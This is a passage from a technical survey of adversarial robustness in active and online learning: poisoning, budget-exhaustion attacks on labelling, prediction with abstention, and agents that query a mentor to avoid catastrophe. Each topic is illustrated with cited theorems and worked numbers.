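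Drawing inputs at random from the pool prevents the attacker from putting all the corrupted inputs first. If 1% of the pool is corrupted and the learner draws 2,000 inputs, about 20 of them will be corrupted. The attacker can still design the corrupted inputs so that the learner queries all 20, which raises their share of the labelling budget above 1%, but the rest stay in the pool undrawn.

In exchange, the learner abstains more often. The first theorem guarantees a prediction wherever all hypotheses within 2η + ε of the truth agree, and the second wherever all those within 5η + 3ε agree. If η and ε are both 1%, the first guarantee excludes inputs within 3% of the true threshold, and the second excludes those within 8%. The target at 0.50 is 2% from the threshold, so neither theorem guarantees a prediction for it. A smaller ε narrows both ranges but requires more queries.

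### How many examples it takes to flip one prediction

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define the robustness of a prediction as the smallest number of training examples that an attacker must change to make it wrong. This measure counts the attacker's changes rather than the learner's queries, and it is zero if the prediction is already wrong.

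Any class that is learnable without an attack provably stays learnable if the number of changed examples grows more slowly than *m*, for instance as √*m*. If that number grows in proportion to *m*, an attacker can in the worst case make a learner of linear classifiers wrong on essentially every target. This is compatible with the guarantees for a fixed η, because those let the learner abstain, and under an unfavourable distribution it may have to abstain on almost everything.

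One of their learners also certifies its predictions. It splits the training data into blocks, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each changed example affects only one block, so if the vote is 60 to 40, an attacker must change at least ten examples to produce a tie.

Gao and colleagues study learners that already have all their labels. For an active learner, the certificate would fail if the blocks shared a labelling budget, because an input injected into one block could use up a label that another block needed. Each block would need its own budget, and the attacker must not be able to choose which block an input goes to.

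### Unlimited injections with free abstention

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, put no limit on the attacker's share of the data. Instead, they change what counts as an error. The attacker first fixes the distribution of clean inputs and the true hypothesis. Each of the T rounds then goes as follows:

1. The attacker decides whether to inject an input.
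2. If so, the attacker picks any input at all. Otherwise a clean input arrives at random from the distribution.
3. The learner predicts a label or abstains, without knowing whether the input was injected.
4. The learner sees the correct label, whatever it did in step 3.

The learner's total error is the number of wrong predictions on all inputs plus the number of abstentions on clean inputs. Abstaining on an injected input doesn't count as an error, so the attacker can inject most of the stream without automatically raising the total.

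The simplest learner predicts when all hypotheses in the version space agree and abstains when they don't. For thresholds, Goel and colleagues show that, however many inputs the attacker injects, this learner makes no mistakes and abstains on at most 2 log T clean inputs on average (about 18 for T = 10,000). They also point out that a disagreement-based active learner queries exactly the inputs on which this learner would abstain.

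In richer classes, such a cautious learner may abstain on nearly every clean input. A better learner sometimes predicts despite disagreement and learns from its mistakes. Given the clean distribution, it can measure its remaining uncertainty by the probability that *k* random clean inputs could still take every possible combination of labels. For each new input, it calculates how much each label, 0 or 1, would reduce this probability. If either label would bring it below 60% of its current value, the learner predicts the label that leaves the probability higher. If that prediction is wrong, the probability falls by more than 40%. If neither label would reduce it that much, the learner abstains, but clean inputs rarely cause this.

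The learner starts with *k* equal to the VC dimension *d* and lowers *k* each time the probability becomes tiny. On average, it makes at most about *d*² log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6*d* clean inputs.

### Why not knowing the clean distribution costs √T

Edelman and Goel's order-√T lower bound applies to learners that don't know the clean distribution. Its proof uses a tree whose nodes are the inputs. When T = 10,000, for example, every node has 100 children. A node's label is positive if the node is on a hidden path down from the root, and negative otherwise. This class has a VC dimension of only 1.

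The attacker divides the stream into 100 blocks of 100 rounds. In the first block, the inputs are random children of the root, exactly one of which is on the path. In the second block, they are random children of that node, and so on down the path. One block, picked at random, is genuine, and its 100 nodes make up the entire clean distribution. The attacker injects the other 99 blocks. The stream looks the same whichever block is genuine.

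Until a block's positive node appears, each new node has at least a 1 in 100 chance of being that node. A learner that predicts "negative" is wrong with that probability. If it abstains, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the block is genuine, in which case the abstention counts as an error. Whatever the learner does, each new node therefore adds at least 0.01 errors on average, and the labels from one block don't help it find the positive node in the next. Over all blocks, the expected total error is at least about 20, or roughly 0.2√T in general.

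A learner given the clean distribution would identify the genuine block. It could abstain in the other 99 without penalty and answer "negative" in the genuine one until corrected, so it would make at most one mistake.

For some classes, learners without this knowledge come close to the lower bound. Edelman and Goel's learner keeps a score built from many small groups of past examples. Each group adds to the score according to how uncertain its labels would be if the learner had never seen them. The learner predicts a label only if a mistake would be informative enough to lower the score by a set amount. The score can't fall below zero and rises by a limited amount each round, which limits the number of mistakes.

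In any set of clean inputs, there are only a few on which injected inputs could make the learner abstain. Clean inputs arrive in random order, so a new one is unlikely to be among those few, which limits the number of abstentions.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extend the results to linear classifiers in any number of dimensions. Their algorithm runs a separate learner for every possible small set of rounds, on the assumption that the set is clean, and combines the learners' predictions by voting. This requires far too many learners to run in practice, so the result only proves what is possible.

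The table gives the bounds on total error against an attacker who adapts to the learner's behaviour. It leaves out constants and, except in the first row, logarithms.

| Class of hypotheses | Clean distribution known? | Total error at most | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any class of VC dimension *d* | yes | *d*² log T | Goel and colleagues |
| Any class of VC dimension 1 | no | √T | Goel and colleagues |
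| Axis-aligned rectangles in *d* dimensions | no | *d*√T | Goel and colleagues |
| Linear classifiers in the plane | no | T^(2/3) | Edelman and Goel |
| Linear classifiers in *d* dimensions | no | *d*^4.67 × T^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |

### When every abstention costs a label

The lower bound also applies to an active learner that asks for a label whenever it abstains. Such a learner sees only the labels it requests, while the learner in the injection model sees all of them. With less information, it can't achieve a lower total error, however large its labelling budget.

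The upper bounds don't carry over, because an active learner spends labels on the injected inputs where it would otherwise abstain. In the tree example, the cautious learner that abstains whenever hypotheses disagree would abstain about 44 times per block, or 4,360 times in all. Only the 44 or so abstentions in the genuine block count as errors, so its total error is within a factor of about two of the lower bound. An active learner that follows the same rule spends 4,360 labels, with a captured share of 99%. With a budget of 100, it usually runs out of labels in the third block, so unless the genuine block is one of the first three, it has probably spent them all before the first clean input arrives.

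In the injection model, an attacker can use up a threshold learner's budget of 100 labels by injecting 100 inputs into its disagreement region, but this hardly changes the learner's error.

An active learner also can't learn from its mistakes on inputs it didn't query. Goel and colleagues describe a class whose positive inputs form several separate bands, and clean inputs rarely fall in one of them. Their learner predicts "negative" for anything between two neighbouring negative examples. If a positive band lies there, the learner discovers it from its first mistake there, provided it sees the label.

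If the target is in the hidden band, the attacker can inject one correctly labelled negative input on each side of it. An active learner with this rule will then misclassify the target without querying it, so the attacker doesn't need to exhaust the budget.

Some of the results hold when the learner sees fewer labels, but the missing labels are the ones an active learner would see. Goel and colleagues note that their learner, which is given the clean distribution, keeps its guarantees if it sees labels only when it predicts, not when it abstains. Yu and Blanchard prove nearly the same error bounds as before for this feedback when the learner is not given the distribution.

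If users reported every message that a spam filter misclassified, the filter could quarantine ambiguous messages without asking staff to label them, and there would be no labelling budget to exhaust.

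## Random querying and spending limits

An attacker can easily exhaust the labelling budget of a learner that uses uncertainty sampling, because the attacker knows what kind of input the learner will query. The learner can respond by choosing its queries at random, or by limiting how many labels it requests in any one period or for any one sender or kind of input. Evaluating either defence requires measuring how many more inputs the attacker must send and how much accuracy the learner loses when nobody attacks.

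### Querying every input with the same probability

Suppose the learner has B = 100 labels and queries each arriving input with probability *p* = 1%, whatever the input contains. An attacker must inject about 10,000 inputs on average to use up the budget, and about 11,700 to be 95% sure of using it up, compared with 100 against uncertainty sampling.

The attacker may not need to do anything, because the learner has only a 1% chance of querying the target even without an attack. Sending the 10,000 messages would only remove that 1% chance.

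The learner's main protection is the chance that labels on other inputs will settle the target's label. In the example with a true threshold of 0.48 and a target of 0.50, a learner that labels 100 random inputs out of 10,000 clean ones has an 87% chance of labelling at least one between 0.48 and 0.50. CAL is almost certain to settle the target's label, using about 18 labels. Random selection had a much greater disadvantage in Sculley and Wachman's spam experiment.

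If labelling can wait until all N inputs have arrived, the learner can pick B of them at random, so the target has a B/N chance of being picked. The learner doesn't need to know N in advance. If B is 100, it can hold the first 100 inputs, then let the *n*th arrival replace a randomly chosen held input with probability 100/*n*, and send the 100 it holds at the end of the day for labelling.

With 10,000 clean inputs, the target has a 1% chance of being queried. An attacker who adds 10,000 inputs halves that chance, and one who adds 90,000 cuts it to 0.1%, but no number of added inputs brings it to zero. The indirect protection also shrinks. Adding 10,000 inputs leaves about 50 labels for clean inputs and a 64% chance that one of them settles the target, while adding 90,000 leaves about ten labels and an 18% chance.

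### Label-efficient prediction

The theory of random querying under a label budget goes by the name of label-efficient prediction. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, set it out as a game between a forecaster and an environment that may be hostile. The forecaster has K experts to choose from, which could be ten candidate spam filters. In each of T rounds:

1. The environment fixes the correct label without revealing it.
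2. The forecaster follows one of the experts.
3. If the forecaster has made fewer than B queries, it may ask for the label. Otherwise the label stays hidden.

The forecaster's regret is how many more mistakes it makes than the best single expert, including in rounds whose labels it never received.

Their forecaster tosses a coin in each round and queries with probability B/T. It keeps a weight for every expert, follows an expert with probability proportional to its weight, and lowers the weights of experts that a queried label proves wrong. With 100 queries in 10,000 rounds, each observed mistake counts as 100, because on average the forecaster sees only one in a hundred. These estimates are correct on average whatever the environment does, and the expected regret is at most

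T × √(2 ln K / B).

For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 2,150 extra mistakes with 100 labels and about 680 with 1,000. If one expert never errs, the bound improves to the order of T ln(KT)/B. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for a fixed number of queries, so no forecaster can do much better in the worst case.

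Average regret per round depends on the label budget B, not the stream length T, so a longer stream doesn't make it worse. This helps against a flood of inputs only if the learner has planned for it. A learner with 100 labels that expects 10,000 inputs and queries each with 1% probability will usually have no labels left after 20,000. Even without a flood, a query probability of exactly B/T exceeds the budget about half the time. To keep that risk below about 1%, the book's formula lowers the probability so that the expected number of queries is roughly 70 for a budget of 100.

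When T is unknown, the forecaster can work in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 inputs and so on, each with its own label allowance. At five labels a block, 100 labels cover 20 blocks and more than a million inputs. The book's guarantee needs slightly more labels, with the total number of queries growing a little faster than log T × log log T. A flood of injected inputs can no longer use up the whole budget quickly, but it still pushes the target into a later and longer block. A target in 1,000th place has about a 1% chance of being queried, and one behind half a million injected inputs has about a 0.002% chance.

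### Why the attacker must not foresee the coin

In the book's model, the environment may react to every past coin toss but must fix each label before the next toss. The guarantee fails without this condition. Suppose one expert always answers 0 and another always answers 1, and the attacker knows in advance which 100 of the 10,000 rounds the forecaster will query. The attacker makes the correct label 0 in those rounds and 1 in the other 9,900. A forecaster that relies on the labels it queries answers 0 throughout and makes 9,900 mistakes, while the expert that always answers 1 makes 100.

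An attacker who can't change labels also benefits from predicting the tosses. If the next toss won't lead to a query, the attacker can send the target then, without a flood. To exhaust the budget, the attacker can let ordinary traffic use up the tosses that don't lead to queries and inject an input only when the next toss will. This reduces the number of injected inputs needed from 10,000 back to 100. A rule such as "label every hundredth message" has this weakness if an outsider can count the messages, and so does a random number generator whose output the attacker can predict.

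### A limited number of human reviews

Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, study a query that is more useful than the one in label-efficient prediction because the answer comes before the learner's decision rather than after it. In their example, a platform must decide whether to flag each post as harmful and can send at most *k* of T posts to human reviewers. The platform sees the reviewer's answer before deciding, so it gets every reviewed post right.

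The platform reviews *k* of T posts, at times it picks at random. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if it later learns the right decision for every post, its regret is the smaller of √T and T/*k*. With 10,000 posts, 1,000 reviews reduce the regret from 100 mistakes to 10. If it learns the right decision only for reviewed posts, the regret is the smaller of T/√*k* and T²/*k*². The same 1,000 reviews then give a regret of 100 mistakes, compared with about 316 if the review answers arrive after the decisions.

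The reviewed posts account for only part of these gains. On those posts the platform often does better than the best fixed policy would, which lets the algorithm make larger updates to its weights on the other posts.

Since the review times don't depend on content, an attacker can't write a post that is more likely to be reviewed. But Russo and colleagues assume an adversary that fixes the whole sequence of posts in advance, and regret is a total over all the posts. With 1,000 reviews for 10,000 posts, a particular harmful post has a 10% chance of being reviewed. If an attacker adds 90,000 harmless posts and the number of reviews stays the same, that chance falls to 1%.

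### The cost on quiet days

Without an attacker, random querying is usually a poor way to choose inputs. In *Selective Sampling for Online Best-arm Identification*, Camilleri, Xiong and colleagues (2021) looked for the rule that needs the fewest labels for a given waiting time when inputs are drawn independently from one smooth distribution. The best rule is deterministic and queries an input exactly when it lies outside a certain ellipse.

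*Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (Cui, Mignacco and Mori, 2026) studies linear classifiers with many features. It allows any query probability between 0 and 1, but the greedy rules it derives use only 0 and 1. Under a label budget, the best schedules it found skip the inputs nearest to and farthest from the decision boundary, querying only those whose distance falls between two limits. These schedules end with a lower error than random querying. An attacker who learns the limits can place every injected input between them.

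Random querying sometimes protects the budget without any loss of efficiency. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) identifies cases with many features in which querying close to the decision boundary is less efficient than uniform sampling.

Querying at random with a fixed probability is optimal in the worst case, but it requires a number of labels proportional to the number of rounds, T, to keep regret to the order of √T. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) presents a forecaster that keeps the same worst-case regret bound but needs only about √T/Δ² labels on easy data, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best expert and the others. For 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.5, that is about 400 labels, ignoring logarithms.

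The learner saves labels by querying less often when the experts agree. If a weighted share *x* of the experts answer 1, the query probability is about 4*x*(1 − *x*) plus a small constant. A 90 to 10 split gives a probability of about 36%, and an even split gives 100%. An attacker who can find inputs that split the experts evenly therefore still needs only one input to use up each label.

When one expert is perfect, Castro and colleagues give a sharper rule. The learner predicts with the majority of the experts that have made no observed mistake, and queries with probability 1/log₂(1/*s*), where *s* is the share of those experts in the minority. It makes at most log₂ K mistakes on average, matching the bound for a majority vote that sees every label.

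Under this rule, the threshold attack needs more inputs. With 101 possible thresholds, the learner has a 15% chance of querying an input that can rule out only one of them. An attacker who works up from the bottom and resends each input until the learner queries it needs about 130 inputs to use up 20 labels, instead of 20. The rule also helps against the one-input attack that defeated the one-third rule. After the injected input at 0.34, only 24% of the remaining thresholds label the target 1, but the learner still queries the target with a probability of 49%. However, the guarantee assumes that the learner can make every query its coin flips select, so it no longer holds once the budget runs out.

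### Random rules that favour uncertain inputs

One of the rules in Sculley's spam filter queries with probability *b*/(*b* + |*p*|), where *p* is the message's score rather than a probability. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, combined this rule with the perceptron, an algorithm that keeps a weight for each feature and changes the weights only after a mistake. With a well-chosen *b*, the expected number of mistakes has the same upper bound as for a perceptron that sees every label. If the inputs have length at most 1 and some boundary through the origin separates them with a margin of 0.1 on each side, *b* = 0.5 gives at most 100 expected mistakes, however long the stream.

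The guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not the number of queries. The expected number of queries is the sum of the query probabilities, and an attacker can make each of them nearly 1. With inputs on the decision boundary, the attacker can use up 100 labels by submitting 100 inputs. The inputs don't have to be exactly on the boundary. With *b* = 0.5, an input with a score of 0.05 still has a 91% chance of being queried, so the attacker would need about 110 inputs on average.

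The attacker may not need to know where the boundary is. The weights are a sum of past inputs that the perceptron misclassified. If the features are words and there is no constant term, a message containing none of the words in those inputs scores exactly zero, and the learner is certain to query it. The algorithm assigns a zero score to the negative class, say legitimate mail. If the message really is legitimate, the prediction is correct and the weights don't change, so the next copy also scores zero. A hundred copies of one harmless message use up the budget without improving the perceptron.

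A new perceptron is the most vulnerable because all its weights are zero. If the first 100 messages to arrive are all legitimate, they use up all 100 labels, and the filter then lets every spam message through. An operator can prevent this by training the filter on some labelled spam and legitimate mail before deploying it.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also give a version that automatically adjusts *b* in proportion to the square root of one plus the number of updates so far. After 99 updates, *b* is ten times its starting value if the length of the longest input stays the same. An attacker can therefore make the filter query more often in general by sending correctly labelled messages that it misclassifies.

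Suppose a rule looks only at the input and queries the target with probability *q*. If the attacker can write inputs that the rule treats like the target but whose labels don't help classify it, about B/*q* of them will use up a budget of B labels. Lowering *q* therefore means the attacker needs more inputs, but it also makes the learner less likely to query the target.

| Chance of a query | Injected inputs needed to use up 100 labels, on average | Chance of missing the target without an attack |
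|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0% |
| 50% | 200 | 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99% |

To do better than random querying, the learner has to use something that distinguishes the injected inputs from the target, such as when they arrive, who sends them, what is at stake or how much they resemble each other. Spending limits are meant to do this.

### Caps per period

Suppose the learner may request four labels an hour instead of 96 at any time of day. An attacker who wants to keep the budget empty all day must then inject inputs every hour rather than in one burst at midnight. But an attacker who controls when the target arrives needs to use up only one hour's labels. This attacker can inject four inputs at ten o'clock and have the target arrive at five past, so the cap reduces the number of injected inputs needed from 96 to four.

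The attacker can also exploit the hourly reset. If the learner must decide immediately whether to query each input, it cannot query a target that arrives after the allowance is used up, even a minute before the reset. If inputs can wait in a queue, the cap only delays the query, and the attacker gets the longest delay by using up the allowance and sending the target early in the hour.

When ordinary borderline inputs arrive in bunches, an hourly cap leaves labels unused in quiet hours and causes the learner to run out in busy ones. Letting unused labels accumulate reduces this problem. If the learner gains four labels an hour and can hold at most 20, an attacker needs 20 inputs to empty a full balance and 32 more to keep it empty for eight hours.

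Random query timing is not enough to protect a learner if the attacker can see when it queries. Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning*, study a learner that divides its time into equal periods and makes one query at a random moment in each. This works well if the stream is fixed in advance, but an adversary that reacts to queries can defeat it without a single false label. Until the query in each period, the adversary shows an input whose label tells the learner nothing useful. For the rest of the period, it shows another input whose label the learner cannot infer. On average, half of each period remains after the query, and the learner is wrong for half of that remaining time, so it errs for a quarter of the total time.

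This is close to a budget-exhaustion attack with a budget of one label per period. Devulapalli and colleagues fix the rule by starting a new period after each query. The learner picks its next query time at random from that full period, so a query can come at any time. The average gap is then half a period, so to keep to 24 queries a day, the learner needs two-hour periods instead of one-hour ones. If the learner reweights the labels suitably, its regret has the same order as for a stream fixed in advance.

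The repair is less effective against a single target, because the chance of another query in the minute after a query is only 1 in 120. An attacker who sees the query, perhaps because an account gets suspended, would do best to send the target immediately.

### Caps per source

If no sender can use more than five labels, an attacker needs 20 identities to drain a budget of 100. These may cost almost nothing if each identity is a free email account, but a good deal if each requires a payment card in a verified name. The remaining ways to attack are therefore to create false identities or steal real users' accounts.

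A cap also creates many small budgets, each easier to exhaust than the overall budget. If the learner counts messages by mail provider, an attacker with an account at the same provider as the target's sender can use up the provider's five labels with five messages. If sender names are easy to forge, the attacker can do the same to any individual sender. On a quiet day, the cap limits labels for large senders whose mail varies widely, and with only 12 active senders the learner can use at most 60 of its 100 labels.

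A stricter version picks senders at random and then labels one random message from each. With 1,000 honest senders and 100 labels, each sender has a 10% chance of being picked. An attacker would need 1,000 false identities to halve that chance, however many messages each one sends. The method is less effective when the target message is the attacker's own, because sending 99 harmless messages from the same account reduces the target's chance of being labelled from 10% to 0.1%.

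### Reserved labels

The learner can reserve 20 of its 100 labels for inputs on which a mistake would be especially harmful. Ordinary borderline messages can then exhaust only the other 80. An attacker can still exhaust the reserve by injecting 20 inputs that look important enough to qualify, a fifth of the number needed to exhaust an undivided budget.

The test for importance should therefore use features that are hard to fake. Anyone can put "urgent invoice" in a subject line, but an attacker who wants a card payment to count as large has to risk a large payment. An attacker can also disguise the target as unimportant so that it never qualifies for the reserve.

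Without an attack, the reserve may leave a fifth of the labels unused. The learner could release these labels in the last hour of the day, but an attacker who knows this can wait until then to exhaust them and then send the target.

Reserving labels for the most uncertain inputs offers no protection, because those are the inputs the attacker sends. Sculley and Wachman's filters kept such a reserve, and injected messages on the boundary would have used it up. Reserving labels for randomly chosen inputs is safer. Mixed query rules do this, and randomised inspection of security alerts applies the same idea. If 80 labels go to the most uncertain inputs and 20 go to inputs drawn at random from a pool of 10,000, an attacker can use up the 80 by flooding the learner with uncertain inputs, but the input the attacker wants to keep unlabelled still has a 0.2% chance of being labelled.

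### Removing near-duplicates

Discarding repeats stops the floods that are easiest to produce, such as the hundred copies sent to the perceptron. It also stops repeats of a message that divides the staff evenly, which Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm would query every time. The attacker now has to write 100 different messages, and the effort this takes depends on how different they must be.

If the learner ignores any input within 0.1 of one it has already labelled, it can label at most 11 inputs on the line from 0 to 1, so an attacker can't exhaust a budget of 20. With ten features on that same range, about 26 billion inputs fit on a grid with the same spacing. Real messages have far more than ten features, and an attacker can reword a message until it no longer counts as a duplicate.

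The filter can also stop the learner from querying the target. Suppose the true threshold is 0.48 and the attacker sends one input at 0.45, which the learner queries and the staff correctly label 0. The target at 0.50 is now within 0.1 of a labelled input, so the filter blocks the query. About 91% of the remaining thresholds label the target 0, so the majority vote wrongly labels it 0. Wider spacing makes flooding harder but this attack easier. Even when there is no attack, it also prevents the learner from querying the closely spaced inputs that would help it locate the boundary.

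### Budget managers for drifting streams

When the correct labels in a stream change over time, the learner must keep requesting labels, so it needs a spending rate instead of a fixed total. A budget manager enforces this rate. A common design maintains a running count *u* of recent queries. With each input, the manager multiplies *u* by 1 − 1/*w*, where *w* sets the length of the memory, and adds 1 if the learner makes a query. The learner may query only while *u*/*w* is below the permitted rate.

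With *w* = 1,000 and a rate of 1%, a learner that hasn't queried anything recently can make 11 queries in a row before the manager stops it. Queries resume after about 90 more inputs. Eleven injected inputs therefore create a gap in which the target can pass without a query, although they have little effect on the long-run budget.

A learner that already spends close to its limit gets about one new label per 100 inputs, and the next borderline input uses it. If 5% of ordinary messages are borderline, a label is available when the target arrives about one time in five. An attacker who adds one borderline message for every ordinary one reduces that to about one in 50. The attacker has to keep sending these messages until the target arrives, because the learner returns to normal within about 100 inputs after they stop.

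Some budget managers adjust the uncertainty threshold instead, for example tightening it by 1% after each query and loosening it by 1% after each input they skip. If an attacker injects a hundred inputs close enough to the boundary that the learner queries every one, the threshold shrinks to 37% of its starting value. A target that would have been queried before the attack may then be too far from the boundary, even if the learner has labelling budget left. Without an attack, the adjustment spreads queries more evenly, but after a burst of ordinary hard cases the learner will skip some inputs it would otherwise have had labelled.

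## When one unlabelled input can cause a catastrophe

A 1% error rate may be good enough for a spam filter, but a low error rate is not very reassuring when any one mistake could kill a patient. A low average risk isn't either, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per round adds up to a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 rounds.

Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total risk to be small. Each round of their model goes as follows:

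1. The agent, as they call the learner, sees an input.
2. It either chooses an action itself or queries a mentor, such as a human doctor supervising an AI doctor, and does what the mentor would do.
3. It earns a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the round passes without catastrophe, given that none has happened before.

The product of the payoffs is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. As the number of rounds T grows, the agent should query the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds, and its total risk should approach the mentor's.

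To act without asking, the agent has to draw on the mentor's answers to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the agent copies the mentor's action from another input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the inputs, where L is a constant. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too. With L = 1, copying an action from an input 0.001 away adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

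### Why rare queries fail in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that, with local generalization alone, an agent that queries its mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

Their proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action carries no risk at the section's edges, but its risk rises towards the middle, up to L/2 divided by the number of sections. The risk never jumps, so local generalization holds, but the learner can't use an answer from one section to infer which action is safe in the next.

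Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, and about 900,000 inputs fall in them. The agent can only guess there, so it picks the risky action about 450,000 times, each with an average 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. Its chance of finishing all the rounds without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must be well above the number of queries and well below the number of rounds. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could query once in each. With a million, each wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent that was always wrong would still have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This range is much narrower for an agent that keeps querying in 10% of rounds. If it queries once per section until its labels run out, the worst choice of sections gives it about a 27% chance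 of catastrophe, however long the stream.

The inputs in this proof are random, and only the pattern of safe and risky actions is adversarial. An attacker who also chose the inputs could put them all in the middle of unqueried sections, which would double the average risk of a wrong action. But someone who only submits inputs can't change which actions are safe, and the real pattern may be much simpler than a series of coin tosses.

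The construction also doesn't describe an attack on a single target, because no one action adds more than a 1 in 20,000 risk. Another proof in the same paper, which drops local generalization and makes every wrong action fatal, comes closer. One hidden section needs a different action from all the others. With 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, the agent has at most about a 10% chance of querying when the first input from the hidden section arrives. If it doesn't query, it almost certainly makes a fatal mistake. The inputs are again random, but an attacker who knows the hidden section can remove that 10% chance by first sending one input from each of 1,000 other sections, if the agent queries them all.

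### When asking for help works

The agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and if that class is learnable when mistakes aren't catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues prove this in two cases.

In one case, the attacker may choose every input freely, but the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that sees every correct answer. In the other case, a finite VC dimension is enough, but the attacker chooses only the distribution each input is drawn from and can't concentrate it too much. For example, the attacker might be able to put every input in the same 1% of the range but not at a single point.

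The restriction on concentration doesn't fit email senders well, because they can choose their exact wording. But thresholds on [0,1] and linear classifiers both have infinite Littlestone dimension, so the main theorem's guarantee doesn't cover either class when an attacker fully controls the inputs.

The algorithm queries the mentor on some inputs at random and gives more weight to policies that agree with the answers. In other rounds, it picks a policy according to these weights. If the mentor did not take the action this policy proposes in any earlier query on a nearby input, the algorithm asks for help.

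The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the damage from each. For a million rounds and inputs with one feature, the agent queries at random 10% of the time and counts an input as unfamiliar if it is more than 0.0001 from every relevant query. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes. With L = 1, each mistake adds at most a 1 in 10,000 risk, so the total risk is at most about 1%.

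With *n* features, the number of queries grows as T^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)), and the added risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2*n*+1)). For a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Features | Queries | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 251,000 | 6% |
| 5 | 534,000 | 28% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% |

The logarithm alone would raise the 1% in the first row to about 14%, so the table shows a trend but doesn't provide usable guarantees. With ten features, the share of rounds with a query falls to 10% only after 10⁴² rounds under the formula.

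### What happens if the labels run out

An attacker can easily exhaust a smaller budget. Suppose the agent can request 100 labels, each input has one feature, and the attacker first sends 100 inputs spaced 0.0002 apart, all below 0.02. Each is unfamiliar, so the agent queries every one. The target then arrives at 0.50, which is 0.48 from the nearest labelled input. The agent would have asked the mentor about it, but has no labels left. Even copying the mentor's action from the nearest labelled input could raise the risk by up to 48 percentage points.

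Reserving labels for high-stakes inputs would be hard here, because the agent never sees its payoffs and may not know which inputs those are. A safe default action would help more, such as a payment system holding an invoice until a person is free to check it. Some systems may not have one, since a car in traffic may have no safe way to wait.

Plaut and colleagues also consider an agent that stops querying at a fixed cap. If it would make *g* queries on average, they set the cap at √(*g*T). The chance of needing more queries than the cap allows is at most √(*g*/T), and the proof assumes that running out always causes a catastrophe. For one feature and a million rounds, the table gives 100,000 queries, so the cap is about 316,000 and the chance of exceeding it is at most 32%. By the same formula, this upper bound falls to 1% only after 10²⁴ rounds. The true chance may be much lower, since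 the proof uses a crude inequality, but an operator with a fixed staff can take little reassurance from the theorem.

For inputs with one feature, a separate algorithm does better, even against an attacker who chooses every input. Suppose the mentor's policy is a threshold, T is a million and L is 1. The agent divides the range into 10,000 buckets, asks the mentor about the first input in each bucket, and copies the answer for later inputs in that bucket. The agent can make mistakes only in the bucket that contains the threshold, and each mistake adds at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe.

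After 100 inputs, a bucket splits in half, and the agent queries the next input in any half that has no label yet. The first 100 inputs in the bucket containing the threshold add at most 1% risk, the next 100 in the half containing the threshold add at most 0.5%, and so on, for a total of at most 2%. The agent needs at most about 30,000 queries, so an attacker can't exhaust a budget of that size.

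If a learner had to be certain, there would be no limit on the number of labels it might need to find a threshold on [0,1]. This agent can stop before it finds the exact threshold because mistakes close to it are nearly harmless, but it still needs a large budget. For 20,000 messages with a single suspicion score, keeping the added risk to 1% takes up to 6,000 labels. With only 100 labels, the bound on the added risk exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If an attacker adds 180,000 messages and the filter still has only 6,000 labels, the bound rises from 1% to 10%, even if the filter was configured for the larger total.

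The guarantee also depends on measuring similarity correctly. A fraudulent invoice may differ from a real one only in the account number. If the agent treats them as near-identical, it copies the answer for the real invoice and pays the fraudulent one. The attacker then doesn't need to exhaust the labelling budget, because the agent doesn't request a label for the fraudulent invoice.

### Actions that can't be undone

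The damage from an irreversible mistake may build up slowly. A robot that drives into a ditch might survive the fall but accomplish nothing afterwards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier results to environments where each action affects what comes next and nobody resets the agent.

A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. The agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell them apart without trying one, and it gets only one try. A mentor who knows the right action solves the problem with one answer.

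Plaut and colleagues measure success by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state, letting each follow its own path, and comparing their total rewards. An agent that enters Hell in the first round therefore loses nearly all the available reward. Some earlier measures compared actions only in the states the agent reached. This agent would count as successful under those measures, because no action in Hell is better than any other.

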